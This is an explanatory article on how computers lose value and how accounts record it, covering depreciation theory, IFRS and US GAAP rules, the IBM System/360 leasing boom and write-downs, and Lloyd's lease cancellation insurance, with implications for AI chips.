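# How earlier computing hardware lost its value, and what that implies for AI chips

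## How computers lose value and how accounts record it

Computers are capital goods. A company pays for one at the start and earns the money back over several years of use, while the machine loses value. Lorries and lathes lose value as they wear out, but a computer usually loses most of its market value while it still works as well as when it was new, because newer machines do the same work for less money. Whoever owns it at that point takes the loss, whether that is the company using it, a firm that leased it out or a lender that has repossessed it.

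The most money is now at stake in accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Many are bought by hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest data-centre fleets, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. The more a company must invest for each dollar of revenue (its capital intensity), the more its results depend on how fast its equipment loses value. Cooper (2026) observes in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that depreciation is becoming one of the largest expenses these companies report, so even modest changes in how they calculate it affect their profits.

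"Depreciation" has two meanings here. Economic depreciation is the fall in a machine's market value over a period, from all causes. Book depreciation is the share of the machine's purchase cost that a company records as an expense in a period. Accountants calculate book depreciation from a schedule they set in advance, so it can differ greatly from economic depreciation, which depends on what buyers pay for used machines.

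### Wear, revaluation and obsolescence

Physical wear explains little of the loss. A two-year-old personal computer runs the same calculations and produces the same documents as it did when new, as Geske, Ramey and Shapiro point out in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?* (2004), but its price has fallen to about a third of what it was. Whelan gives further evidence from IBM equipment in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (2002). IBM sold the equipment with a service contract and repaired or replaced whatever wore out, so wear should have cost the owners nothing, but the machines still lost value quickly.

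Most of the loss is revaluation, which happens when new machines of equal power become cheaper. If a new computer costs $750, nobody will pay $1,000 for an old one of the same speed, so the old one's price drops to match, however good its condition. Obsolescence is the further loss when a machine still works but no longer suits current software, networks or tasks. Geske and colleagues remark that they could have written their paper fifteen years earlier on an IBM AT, an early desktop computer, almost as well as on a new laptop. Using the same IBM AT in 2004 would have been much harder, because its storage media and software were no longer compatible with the computers around it.

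Revaluation also speeds up obsolescence. When computing power gets cheaper, developers write software and build networks that need more of it, so older machines perform less well. A slowdown in hardware progress should therefore reduce losses from both revaluation and obsolescence.

In *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, Dunn, Doms and colleagues (2004) use an invented example to show how revaluation and ageing together lower a PC's price. The price of a new PC stays at $1,000, but each year's model is 25% better. A one-year-old PC sells for $550, a loss of 45%. They attribute 25 percentage points of that loss to revaluation, since the same computing power now costs about 25% less, and the other 20 to ageing, which for PCs mostly means obsolescence. If the pattern continues, the PC is worth $302.50 after two years and about $50 after five.

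The sum is only approximate. Getting 25% more computing power for the same money cuts the price of that power by 20%. Losses of 25% and 20% that act together leave 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the value, a loss of 40% rather than 45%. Dunn and colleagues leave out this overlap because they consider it small compared with the two rates. The omission makes little difference for a building that loses 2% a year, but for computers it amounts to several percentage points.

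The choice of words causes more trouble than the rounding. Dunn and colleagues collected the terms that earlier economists had used for the two quantities in their example:

| Economists | The 20 points from ageing | The whole 45 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fraumeni | depreciation | depreciation and revaluation |
| Oliner | partial depreciation | full depreciation |
| Wykoff | economic depreciation | economic depreciation and revaluation |
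| Diewert; Hill | cross-section depreciation | time-series depreciation |

A "depreciation rate" of 20% and one of 45% can therefore describe the same computer. Wykoff uses "economic depreciation" for the narrow quantity, but here it always means the whole loss. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, confused the two until December 2003. It valued the country's stock of PCs with a schedule that left a machine 10% of its value after five years. That schedule covered the whole loss, but the bureau applied it to investment figures already adjusted for falling computer prices, so it counted the price fall twice.

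A company that starts and ends the year with ten working computers has kept its physical capital intact, though they will earn less in future. Hayek, Pigou and Hicks argued in 1941 and 1942 over whether that lost future income counts as capital used up, and Dunn and colleagues report that economists had still not settled the question. The whole loss in value is what matters to someone who must sell the machine or has lent against it.

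### The cost of a year's use

Loss of value is usually the largest part of what it costs to own a computer for a year. Economists call that yearly cost the user cost, and Geske and colleagues give the formula in its simple form:

R = P × (r + δ − π)

In words, the user cost R is the price of a new machine (P) times the interest rate (r), plus depreciation (δ), minus the change in price (π). Depreciation here means only the yearly loss of value from ageing. The change in price compares new machines of equal power. It is negative for computers, so subtracting it raises the user cost.

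With the $1,000 PC and an interest rate of 5%, the user cost is 1,000 × (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.25), or $500 a year. In a competitive market, that would also be the yearly rent. Suppose a leasing company expects new machines to get cheaper by only 10% a year. It calculates a user cost of $350 and charges that as rent. If prices in fact fall by 25%, it loses about $150 on each machine in the first year, even if every customer pays on time and nothing breaks.

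Geske and colleagues caution that the formula is only an approximation when applied to whole years, and a poor one for computers because the rates are so large. Dunn and colleagues add taxes, because an investment tax credit or permission to deduct the cost sooner makes a machine cheaper to own.

### When owners switch off a working machine

The formula leaves out running costs, the cash spent to keep a machine in service, including power, space, support and maintenance. These costs can exceed the price of the hardware. Whelan cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that in 1998 companies spent $2.30 on IT staff and consultants for every $1 spent on computers.

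Whelan's model adds this support cost to a model that Robert Solow published in 1959. In Solow's model, a machine earns less each year, but its owner never has a reason to scrap it because it still brings in some income. Whelan assumes the owner also pays a fixed share of the purchase price each year for support. At 15%, a $1,000 computer costs $150 a year to support. Its earnings fall about as fast as the price of equally powerful new machines, because companies move staff and other equipment over to the newer ones. Once the earnings drop below the support cost, the owner switches the machine off, although it still works.

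A hypothetical machine earns $100 a year when new and costs $20 a year to run. Its earnings fall by 30% a year, so they equal the running cost when 100 × 0.7^t = 20, which gives t = ln 0.2 ÷ ln 0.7, or about 4.5 years. The value in the table below is the sum of all future surplus (earnings minus running cost), ignoring interest.

| Age in years | Earnings, $ a year | Surplus over running cost, $ a year | Value, $ | Fall in value over the past year |
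|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 134 | |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 48% |
| 2 | 49 | 29 | 31 | 56% |
| 3 | 34 | 14 | 10 | 68% |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 1 | 90% |
| 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Earnings fall at a steady 30%, but the computer's value falls faster than that from the start, and faster still as it nears the end of its use. This happens because the running cost takes a growing share of earnings and fewer years of use remain. Whelan argues that this explains why studies of used mainframes found that the rate of loss rose with age, which ordinary wear would not produce.

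A machine's retirement date depends on economic conditions, so it can change. If the running cost is $30 instead of $20, the same machine lasts 3.4 years. If earnings fall by 20% a year instead of 30%, it lasts 7.2 years. A jump in electricity prices can force the retirement of a machine that was profitable the month before, and a shortage of new machines can keep an old one in use.

Buyers can foresee all this, so it affects what a machine must earn from the beginning. Whelan's solution combines two conditions: earnings equal the support cost on the day of retirement, and the surplus over the whole life, discounted for interest and wear, repays the purchase price. Together they fix the life T:

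e^(hT) = (a + h) × (1/s + 1/a) − (h/a) × e^(−aT)

Here h is the yearly rate at which new machines of equal power get cheaper, s is the yearly support cost as a share of the purchase price, and a is the interest rate plus the rate of physical wear. As an example, Whelan sets h at 20%, s at 7%, interest at 3% and wear at 9%, which gives a life of about 9.5 years. Doubling the support cost cuts it to 7.2 years, and raising the price decline to 30% instead cuts it to 7.1. With the original values, a $1,000 machine must initially earn about $470 a year, compared with $320 if support were free. Support accounts for only $70 of the difference. The other $80 makes up for the income the owner gives up by retiring the machine early.

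A machine with a low market value can therefore still do a lot of work. Whelan gives the example of a lightbulb known to last exactly ten years at full power. In its ninth year it is nearly worthless but still as bright as when it was new. He estimated that the productive stock of US mainframes in 1997 was 72% larger than the official figure, which weighted old machines by their value.

The model makes the simplifying assumption that all machines of one vintage retire on the same day and have no scrap value, whereas real retirements spread over years. Whelan tried support costs that rose or fell with age and reports that his results for US growth hardly changed. The model added nothing for printers, which he attributes to the slow fall in their prices. Retiring machines that still work is characteristic of equipment that improves fast.

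### Spreading the cost over a useful life

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, separates four ways of valuing a chip that people tend to mix up: what the company paid for it (historical cost), what it will earn inside the business (value in use), what a buyer would pay for it today (exit value) and what the same computing capability would cost to buy now (replacement value). Revaluation is a fall in replacement value, and economic depreciation is a fall in exit value. An owner deciding whether to switch a machine off looks at value in use. Book depreciation instead spreads the historical cost over time, without trying to track market prices.

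To spread a machine's cost over time, a company must estimate its useful life, the period over which the company expects to use it, and its residual value, the amount it should sell for at the end of that life or of a lease. American companies apply US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP), while many companies elsewhere apply the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* (IAS 16) requires managers estimating useful life to consider expected usage, wear, legal limits such as the end of a lease, and technical or commercial obsolescence. An expected drop in the selling price of the machine's output can be a sign of obsolescence. IAS 16 also requires managers to review both estimates at least once a year.

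A computer's useful life depends on the company that owns it as well as on the machine. If a firm replaces its servers every three years, their useful life for that firm is three years, even if the next owner will run them for another five. Cooper therefore does not treat different useful lives for similar servers as proof that one company is wrong.

Under IAS 16, depreciation begins when a machine is in place and ready for use. An accelerator stored in a warehouse until its data centre has power loses market value from the day of delivery, but its owner does not yet record any depreciation.

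The simplest method is straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount in every year of the useful life. A $40,000 machine with a six-year life and no residual value costs $6,667 a year. Sum-of-years'-digits depreciation charges more in the early years. For a six-year life, the accountant adds 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 and charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21. The last column below shows what the machine would be worth if it lost 45% a year, like the PC in the earlier example. That rate is an illustration, not an estimate for AI chips.

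| Year | Straight-line charge, $ | Book value at year end, $ | Sum-of-years'-digits charge, $ | Book value at year end, $ | Value at a 45% yearly loss, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,667 | 33,333 | 11,429 | 28,571 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 6,667 | 26,667 | 9,524 | 19,048 | 12,100 |
| 3 | 6,667 | 20,000 | 7,619 | 11,429 | 6,655 |
| 4 | 6,667 | 13,333 | 5,714 | 5,714 | 3,660 |
| 5 | 6,667 | 6,667 | 3,810 | 1,905 | 2,013 |
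| 6 | 6,667 | 0 | 1,905 | 0 | 1,107 |

After two years the straight-line book value is more than twice the assumed market value, a gap of about $14,600. The faster method roughly halves the gap. Both methods charge $40,000 in the end, so the choice only moves profit between years. But if a company buys more machines every year, the straight-line method can raise its reported profits for a long time, because it charges less than the faster method for newer machines, and these always outnumber the older ones.

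Noland, in *The sum-of-years' digits depreciation method*, notes that US and international rules both accept the method for financial reports, and that American companies could use it for tax until 1981. A US tax regulation in the Tax Notes collection gives the example of a $6,000 asset bought in January 1954 with a ten-year life and a $500 salvage value. The owner deducts 10/55 of $5,500, or $1,000, in the first year and 9/55, or $900, in the second.

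Under IAS 16, a company should choose the depreciation method that best matches how it uses up the machine's benefits. Rajgopal also thinks depreciation should ideally match the timing of those benefits. If a computer's earnings fall steeply, as in Whelan's model, this suggests charging more depreciation in the early years. But the standard rules out depreciation in proportion to revenue, because revenue also depends on prices, selling effort and other factors.

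Residual value can offset part of the effect of a shorter life, as Cooper points out. The size of the offset depends on the price of used machines. A company that sells its $40,000 machine after three years would charge $13,333 a year if it expected no residual value. If it expected to sell the machine for $16,000, it would charge $8,000 a year, not far above the $6,667 charged by a company that keeps the machine for six years. But at the values in the last column of the table, the sale would bring only $6,655, and the yearly charge would be $11,115.

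### Changing the estimate

In Rajgopal's example, a $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over a four-year useful life but $5,000 a year over eight, so the longer estimate raises annual profits "though nothing real has changed". When a company revises the useful life partway through, the new estimate affects only the current year and future ones. In IAS 8, its standard on accounting policies and estimates, the IASB treats such a revision as a response to new information, and the company must disclose its nature and amount. The company must restate earlier years only if it made a material error, such as misusing facts available at the time.

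Suppose the company has charged $20,000 after two years of a four-year life. If it then extends the life to six years, it spreads the remaining $20,000 over four more years at $5,000 a year. That is half the previous charge and less than the $6,667 a year it would have recorded if it had assumed six years from the start. If it instead cuts a six-year life to four after two years, it must charge the remaining $26,667 over two years, and its yearly expense doubles to $13,333. Cooper, who finds the hyperscalers' estimates reasonable, counts this treatment of revisions as one of two real defects in the numbers. In the years after a change, the depreciation charge is a bad guide to what the equipment costs to use and to replace.

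### Write-downs

When a company can no longer recover a machine's book value, it writes the value down immediately instead of spreading the correction over future years. This write-down is called an impairment. The US and international tests for impairment differ in ways that matter for computers.

Deloitte's *Overview of the Accounting and Reporting for Long-Lived Assets and Discontinued Operations* explains that, under US rules, a company only has to test equipment when events suggest a problem, if it plans to keep that equipment. The company adds up the cash it expects from using and disposing of the equipment, without discounting for time. It takes a write-down only if the total is less than the book value, in which case it reduces the book value to fair value, roughly what the equipment would sell for. The accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies stresses that the cash-flow step only checks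 whether a write-down is needed and does not measure the loss.

Under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004), a company must look for signs of impairment at the end of every reporting period. The signs include technological change, obsolescence, idle equipment and a fall in market value significantly greater than expected from age and normal use. A steep fall does not meet this last condition if it was expected. If there is a sign, the company compares the asset's book value with its recoverable amount, which is the higher of its sale value after selling costs and the discounted cash flows from its continued use.

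The straight-line machine from the table shows how the two tests differ, and how a small change in a manager's forecast can lead to a large loss under US rules. After two years its book value is $26,667 and its assumed market value is $12,100. If the owner expects it to bring in $6,750 a year for four more years, the undiscounted total is $27,000. That exceeds the book value, so under the US test the owner writes off nothing. Discounted at 10%, the same cash is worth about $21,400, so under the international test the owner writes off about $5,300. If the forecast falls to $6,500 a year, the undiscounted total is $26,000, the machine fails the US test, and the owner has to write it down to $12,100, a loss of nearly $14,600.

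Companies seldom test one machine on its own. Deloitte's *Grouping Long-Lived Assets Classified as Held and Used* explains that a US company must test assets as a group if they earn cash together, and that international rules use a similar unit. A row of old accelerators can therefore lose most of its market value without any write-down, as long as the data centre around it earns enough. If values recover, a company under international standards may have to reverse an earlier write-down, while US rules, according to the exam-preparation site Achievable, prohibit this for assets that the company continues to use.

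### Parts with different lives

The parts of a server or a data centre age at different rates. Under IAS 16, a company must separately depreciate each part whose cost is significant in relation to the whole. The standard example is an aircraft, with one schedule for the airframe and another for the engines. US GAAP has no such requirement, which Cooper sees as the other defect in the hyperscalers' figures.

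Suppose a $40,000 system contains $30,000 of chips that last four years and $10,000 of casing, power and cooling equipment that lasts twelve. Weighted by cost, the average life is six years, so a company that treats the system as one asset records $6,667 of depreciation a year. Separate schedules give $7,500 for the chips and $833 for the rest, or $8,333 in each of the first four years. When the company removes the chips after year four, $10,000 of their cost is still on the books under the single schedule, and the company must write it off at once. Cooper thinks early depreciation on AI infrastructure may well be lower than separate schedules would produce, even where companies estimate every useful life honestly.

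## Rented mainframes and the leasing companies, 1957 to 1971

Most companies that used an IBM computer in the 1950s and 1960s rented it from IBM, which took the loss when the machine fell in value. Strickland recalls in *IBM Rental Practice* that rent for the IBM 1401, a business computer announced in 1959, started at $2,500 a month, though most customers paid more, often $6,000 to $10,000. The rent covered 176 hours of use a month, about one shift each working day. A meter recorded how long the processor ran, and customers paid extra for further hours.

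IBM rented out its mainframes (the central processors) for 90 days at a time and peripherals, such as disk drives and printers, for 30, according to Browning (1977). Browning was a federal appeals judge ruling on a leasing company's antitrust suit, *Greyhound Computer Corporation, Inc. v. International Business Machines Corporation*. Customers whose needs changed from year to year wanted to be able to return a machine. One manager testified that his company had bought a large computer and rented a smaller one at the same time, because it did not want to own a machine it might outgrow. Renting also gave IBM a steady income, and machines that stayed on rent after they were fully depreciated were very profitable. IBM could also move customers to a new model more easily when they had no money tied up in the old one.

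In 1956 IBM settled a government antitrust suit by accepting a consent decree, a court order agreed between the two sides, that required it to sell its machines as well as rent them. Leasing companies could then buy IBM computers and rent them out in competition with IBM. According to Reason's *IBM* (1974), they spread the cost over a longer life than IBM did and charged lower rents. *Historical Narrative The 1960s* (1980) explains that, until January 1966, the decree also prevented IBM from holding a customer to a lease for much more than a year. IBM still rented only on short terms for the rest of the decade. Leasing companies could therefore offer a discount to anyone willing to commit for longer.

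IBM's economists wrote the *Narrative* as testimony for the company's defence in a later antitrust case, United States v. IBM, so they had a reason to show that the leasing companies competed hard with IBM and had brought their losses on themselves.

### MAI and the older machines

Management Assistance Inc. (MAI) was one of the first companies to take the opportunity. Two Costa Ricans, Walter Oreamuno and Jorge González-Martén, had founded it in the mid-1950s as a consulting firm. It first leased out IBM's punched-card machines and later added computers. Until late 1963, as Browning explains, IBM discounted its used second-generation computers (those built with transistors) by 10% a year, up to 75%. A leasing company could therefore buy an old computer for a quarter of its original price and make a profit quickly.

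In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that could run the same programs. IBM's earlier computers came in several incompatible families, so a customer that outgrew one often had to rewrite its programs. MAI's leases ran for two years, and customers cancelled them as they moved to the 360. Oreamuno went on buying older equipment for customers who did not need the new machines. In 1967 MAI wrote down its old hardware by $17 million, and Oreamuno resigned. By 1970 the company had revenue of $60 million and debts of $140 million, and it owed $28 million more than it owned. In 1971 a new president moved the leasing business into a subsidiary that was to sell off the equipment, and MAI recovered by making minicomputers.

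Most of MAI's loss was obsolescence, because the old machines could not run the programs that customers were now writing.

### How a lease made money

System/360 also set off a much larger leasing boom, because the new machines looked like a safe purchase. They had a huge number of potential users, their parts were interchangeable, and IBM had spent so heavily on their software that leasing companies expected the machines to stay usable for a very long time. Greyhound, a subsidiary of the bus company, had been leasing out computers since 1961. Leasco started the same year and Randolph in 1965. Boothe wrote its first 360 lease in November 1967, and Itel wrote its first lease in March 1968.

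Whether leasing companies could make money depended on the multiplier, the purchase price divided by IBM's monthly rent. According to the evidence before Browning, the multiplier averaged 42.5, after discounts and excluding maintenance, when Greyhound bought its 360s. At that ratio, a system that cost $1 million rented from IBM for about $23,500 a month. If a leasing company charged 20% less, or about $226,000 a year, a two-year lease would recover 45% of the price. Even a five-year lease would leave less than 5% a year to cover interest and all other costs.

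Itel normally leased its computers for two to five years. Boothe's leases ran for one to five, and its customers could generally leave after 12 months if they paid a fee. The leasing companies' profit therefore depended on what a second or third customer would pay for the same machine. The first customer was easy to find, because the leasing companies let IBM's salesmen design a system and persuade the buyer, then offered the same equipment for less. Itel signed leases on $130 million worth of equipment in 1968, with a sales staff that grew from about one person to between five and eight.

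IBM gave a single age discount on the 360, 12% after the first year, so waiting for prices to fall, as MAI had done, was no longer profitable. Greyhound spent a total of $171 million on 360s, about $150 million of it by the end of 1968.

From 1962 the US government also offered an investment tax credit, which let the buyer of new equipment subtract part of the price from its tax bill. Browning puts its effect at about 12% of the price of an IBM machine. To claim the full credit, a company had to depreciate the equipment over at least eight years. The leasing companies did so, but manufacturers usually could not claim all of it because they depreciated their rental machines faster. Assuming a long useful life therefore cut a leasing company's tax bill as well as raising its reported profit.

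The credit also affected who owned the equipment. Transamerica, a large financial group, bought disk and tape drives that were already on lease and left their manufacturers to collect the rent, do the repairs and find the next customer. *In Re IBM Peripheral EDP Devices, Etc* (Schnacke, 1979), the ruling in Transamerica's suit against IBM, found that Transamerica's only function was to supply capital. It took legal ownership instead of lending the money partly because it expected to claim the credit.

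### Ten years or six

*Proceedings* (1971), from a hearing of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), described two ways for a lessor to account for a lease. If the lease passed most of the risks of ownership to the customer, the lessor treated it much like a loan. If the lessor kept those risks, including obsolescence, it recorded the rent as revenue and deducted depreciation on the machine, so its profit depended directly on the useful life it chose.

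IBM depreciated its computers over six years, according to Browning. *Historical Narrative The 1960s* gives four years for Control Data, five for General Electric and six for Honeywell. Some leasing companies used eight years, but ten was more typical, usually with a residual value of 10%. Greyhound, Boothe, Itel and Randolph all depreciated their IBM 360s over ten years.

The same $1 million system brings in $226,000 a year. If interest and other costs come to $80,000, that leaves $146,000 before depreciation. Depreciation is straight-line in both columns of the table, with no residual value for the six-year life.

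| | Ten years, 10% residual value | Six years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation | $90,000 | $167,000 |
| Reported result in the first year | profit of $56,000 | loss of $21,000 |
| Book value after three years | $730,000 | $500,000 |

The leasing companies often improved their early results further by counting the tax credit at once and postponing marketing, interest and start-up costs to later years.

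Good profits pushed up share prices, which made it easy to raise money for more machines, and each new machine added to reported profit. Boothe sold shares to the public at $18 in May 1968, and they closed near $50 on the first day. IBM estimated that the leasing companies had bought $200 million of its equipment by 1965 and $2.5 billion by 1969. IBM itself gave them $313.5 million of instalment credit between 1968 and 1970, and would accept five dollars of debt for each dollar of equity, even though it believed the value of their equipment was "substantially overstated".

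Abraham Briloff, an accounting professor, attacked the leasing companies' accounts in the financial weekly *Barron's* in December 1968. He objected to the slow depreciation, the early use of the tax credit and the postponed costs, and he thought the accounts' main purpose was "to create an air of excitement" about performance. The bank Morgan Guaranty Trust described the policies as among the most liberal the profession allowed. IBM's economists chose these quotations because they helped IBM's case, but Briloff was writing before the large write-downs, and a bank had its own reasons to care whether borrowers' profits were real.

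Browning gave the best defence of the ten-year life. He found "ample evidence" that each generation of IBM computers had an economic life of about ten years, and he thought a jury could reasonably accept depreciation of 10% a year. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because the court had to read the evidence in Greyhound's favour and IBM had not yet presented its own. Even if the ten-year life was right, it was wrong to depreciate a computer by the same amount each year, because it earns less as it ages. If its rent falls by 15% a year, the example system brings in about $1.2 million over ten years, compared with $2.26 million if the rent never falls. With the falling rent, the owner would have only about $200,000 left after paying for the machine to cover ten years of interest and other costs.

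### Old 360s against new 370s

The leasing companies ran short of money before IBM replaced the 360. In 1969 interest rates rose sharply, share prices fell and Congress withdrew the investment tax credit, which did not return until 1971. Diebold, another large lessor, reported that scarce credit had brought the business "to a virtual standstill". In June 1969 IBM also began to charge separately for training and technical support, and cut its rents and prices by 3%. A Greyhound witness put the value of those services at about 15% of the purchase price. Leasing companies had already paid for the services when they bought their machines, and now had to match IBM's lower rents without receiving them.

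The first leases were also running out. For the first time, many of the leasing companies had to find new users for large numbers of machines without IBM's salesmen. They had to pay to remove and reinstall the machines, and a returned machine's disk drives and other features often did not suit the next customer.

In June 1970 IBM announced the first models of System/370, which did more work for the money than System/360. This time customers could go on using the old machines much as before, so the loss was mainly revaluation. A leasing company could keep a 360 on rent if it cut the price far enough. A 1966 study by IBM's analysts had observed that "there is always a price" at which an outdated machine is better value than a new one. In March 1969 IBM managers estimated that a discount of only about 30% would let 360s compete effectively with the 370 at the prices then planned. IBM later reduced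 the 370's purchase prices, which lowered the price at which a 360 was still worth having.

In January 1971 two of IBM's top executives, Vincent Learson and Frank Cary, visited sales offices and found that leasing companies were leasing out returned 360s at reduced rents, for terms of only 12 to 18 months. Some were selling them at half the original price and letting the buyer pay two or three years later. That June, an advertisement by the lessors' trade association offered savings of 15% to 45%, according to *Historical Narrative The 1970s* (1980), the next part of the same testimony.

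The leasing companies also improved the old machines by adding new software and cheaper memory and disk drives from other manufacturers. Itel claimed in its advertising that a rebuilt 360/50 outperformed IBM's 370/135 and cost $50,000 a year less. IBM's internal sales reports from 1974 onwards include cases where customers returned a 370, or cancelled an order for one, and took a leasing company's 360 instead.

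All this helped IBM argue that it faced strong competition, but exhibits from its opponent, Greyhound, also show that IBM's share of the revenue from leasing general-purpose computers fell from 82.5% in 1964 to 64.7% in 1970.

In May 1971 IBM introduced the Fixed Term Plan, which cut the rent on some peripherals by 8% for a one-year lease and 16% for a two-year lease, and dropped the charge for extra shifts. Strickland remembers it as a response to the leasing companies. *IBM fighting the Plug-Compatible Manufacturers*, which draws on the record of another lawsuit, presents it as a response to companies that made cheaper copies of IBM's disk and tape drives. Both groups were undercutting IBM at the time. IBM did not offer a long lease on processors until 1973.

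### The write-downs

When IBM announced the 370, the average 360 owned by a leasing company was two and a half to three years old and had at least seven years of depreciation left. In the worked example, a three-year-old system on the ten-year schedule has a book value of $730,000. Selling it at half the original price would bring $500,000, a loss of $230,000. If the owner had depreciated it over six years, as IBM did, the book value would already be $500,000. Half price was the low end of what IBM's executives saw, but it shows how far the sale price could fall below book value.

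*Historical Narrative The 1970s* lists what five companies wrote off:

| Company | Period | Amount written off |
|---|---|---|
| DPF | 1970 to 1974 | more than $53 million |
| Boothe | 1971 to 1973 | more than $50 million |
| Diebold | 1972 to 1974 | more than $46 million |
| Rockwood | 1973 | more than $41 million |
| Leasco | 1974 | $12 million |

In November 1970, five months after the first 370 announcement, Boothe bought another lessor's $50 million portfolio. It then reported owning $220 million of 360 equipment, and its write-off came to nearly a quarter of that. Boothe's president regarded the 370 as an extension of the 360 line and thought the real next generation was still a long way off. Greyhound and DPF also chose not to buy 370s at first.

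Itel, Leasco and Randolph began leasing out 370s soon after the first deliveries. Itel later bought, or arranged for others to buy, nearly $1 billion of them before it collapsed at the end of the decade. Leasco moved early to the new machines but still took a write-off on its old ones. A leasing company could survive a write-off, and Boothe was still in business in 1978, when it received $50 million for a terminal manufacturer it had built up.

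Greyhound blamed IBM and offered evidence that it had raised the multiplier from 42.5 to 48 on the 370, partly by increasing maintenance charges on machines that cost less to maintain. Browning thought a jury could find, based on an internal IBM memorandum, that IBM's actions caused nearly twice as much of the harm as the economy did. The higher multiplier made 370s a worse investment, which could explain why Greyhound missed out on new business, but not why the 360s its rivals already owned were worth less than the rivals' books showed. It also did not close the market permanently. By IBM's count, leasing companies had bought about $3.0 billion of 370 processors and memory by 1978, compared with $1.3 billion for the 360.

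A better explanation for the write-downs is that the companies depreciated each machine over ten years from the day they bought it. A 360 bought new in 1966 had about four years before the 370 appeared, and one bought new in 1968 had only two. IBM estimated that leasing companies made more than 85% of their purchases of 360 processors and memory after January 1968. IBM's management told shareholders in the later 1960s that it expected those purchases to fall because many 360 products had been on the market for over four years.

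Some newcomers learned from this. Alanthus, which began leasing out 370s in May 1971, depreciated all of them to one fixed date about ten years ahead, so machines bought later were depreciated over fewer years. It mostly avoided peripherals, which went out of date faster than processors. Before Ford Motor Credit entered the business in 1972, it studied twelve of the companies that leased out 360s and concluded that depreciating the machines over ten years to a 10% residual value had been too slow.

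## Computer leases with guaranteed values, 1975 to 1990

In the 1960s, leasing companies bore the loss themselves when a used IBM machine sold for less than they had planned. From the mid-1970s, they could pay an insurer to cover that loss or shift it to a lender, and some gave their customers generous rights to return old equipment. All of these contracts depended on a machine's future value, which in turn depended on when IBM chose to release a better one.

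### How a right to cancel works as a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price. If the market price falls below that, the holder can still sell at the fixed price, and whoever granted the option takes the loss.

Suppose a leasing company buys a computer for $1 million and leases it out for five years at $200,000 a year. Ignoring interest, the rent exactly repays the purchase price. The customer may leave without penalty after three years, when it has paid $600,000 and $400,000 of rent remains. The leasing company sees little danger in this because it expects the machine to be worth 40% of its original price by then, so it could sell a returned machine for $400,000 to replace the lost rent.

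IBM then releases a better machine, and the old one is now worth only 15% of its original price. The customer cancels because it can buy an equivalent machine for $150,000 instead of paying another $400,000 in rent. The leasing company sells the returned machine for $150,000, which is $250,000 less than the rent it lost. In effect, the customer has sold the machine back for the $400,000 of rent it no longer owes.

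The table gives the result for other values, assuming that the machine will be worth nothing after year five.

| Machine's value after three years | What the customer does | What the leasing company still collects | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | stays | $400,000 in rent | none |
| $400,000 | stays or leaves | $400,000 | none |
| $250,000 | leaves | $250,000 from a sale | $150,000 |
| $150,000 | leaves | $150,000 from a sale | $250,000 |

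A residual value guarantee has the same effect, but only on one date. If an insurer guarantees the leasing company $400,000 at the end of a three-year lease and the machine sells for $150,000, the insurer pays the $250,000 difference. Schallheim and McConnell, in *A Model for the Determination of "Fair" Premiums on Lease Cancellation Insurance*, class this guarantee as a European put, which the holder can use only on one date. They liken cancellation insurance to an American put, because the customer can cancel on any of several rent dates.

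They also calculated what cancellation cover should cost. In one example, a customer makes five yearly payments and can cancel before either of the last two. If the machine loses an average of 5% of its value a year, a fair premium is 2% to 3% of its price, depending on how uncertain the loss is. The premium rises to about 10% of the price if the machine loses 15% a year, and to 19% if it loses 25%. With a third chance to cancel, the premium for a machine losing 25% a year rises to 32%.

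When a machine loses 25% of its value a year, the uncertainty barely affects the premium. The rent stays level while the machine's value falls so fast that the customer is almost certain to leave at the first opportunity, so the insurer should expect a loss on every lease.

Insuring many machines spreads the risk only if they don't all depend on the same supplier. Suppose an insurer estimates a one-in-ten chance of the $250,000 loss and charges $25,000 a machine. With 100 unrelated machines, about ten will lead to claims, and the $2.5 million in premiums will cover them. If all 100 are the same IBM model, a single announcement can lead to 100 claims totaling $25 million.

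The loss may not show in the accounts at first. With straight-line depreciation over five years and no residual value, the machine's book value after three years is $400,000, which matches the original forecast. The insurer has collected its premium and paid nothing, and its guarantee is a contingent liability, an amount it will owe only if a particular event happens. Unless somebody regularly compares the guarantee with current prices for used machines, the loss first appears when customers end their leases.

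### The Lloyd's policies

Lloyd's of London is an insurance market in which syndicates of investors back policies and share the profits and losses. According to Schallheim and McConnell, Lloyd's introduced lease cancellation insurance in 1974. Under a typical policy, the leasing company paid the whole premium at the start. If the customer cancelled, the leasing company had to sell or re-lease the machine on terms the insurer approved. If it sold the machine, the insurer paid the remaining rent minus the sale price, less a deductible. In the example above, a 10% deductible would reduce the payment from $250,000 to $225,000.

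*Insuring income* (Emmrich, 1979) reported an argument over whether Lloyd's underwriters should have insured computer leases at all. Lloyd's had banned financial guarantees in the 1930s, after a syndicate collapsed over policies that guaranteed the income from car leases. An American broker, H. T. Chester, defended the computer policies. He said they paid only if a solvent customer left because better equipment was available, not if a customer went bankrupt. He considered it a real hazard that a new machine could "knock the legs out from under the old stuff".

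Chester was right that this was not ordinary credit insurance, but that did not make the risk easier to insure. Schallheim and McConnell point out that a manufacturer that leases out its own machines could buy cancellation cover and then cause claims by bringing out a better model. The lessors that Lloyd's insured did not make the machines, so they could not do this, but they could take on more risk because they had cover. Parry Mitchell, who ran a British leasing company, told the newspaper *Business Insurance* that the policies let lessors sign a vast amount of business they had been turning away. He said that when his firm tried to warn a prominent broker, the broker told it to "get lost".

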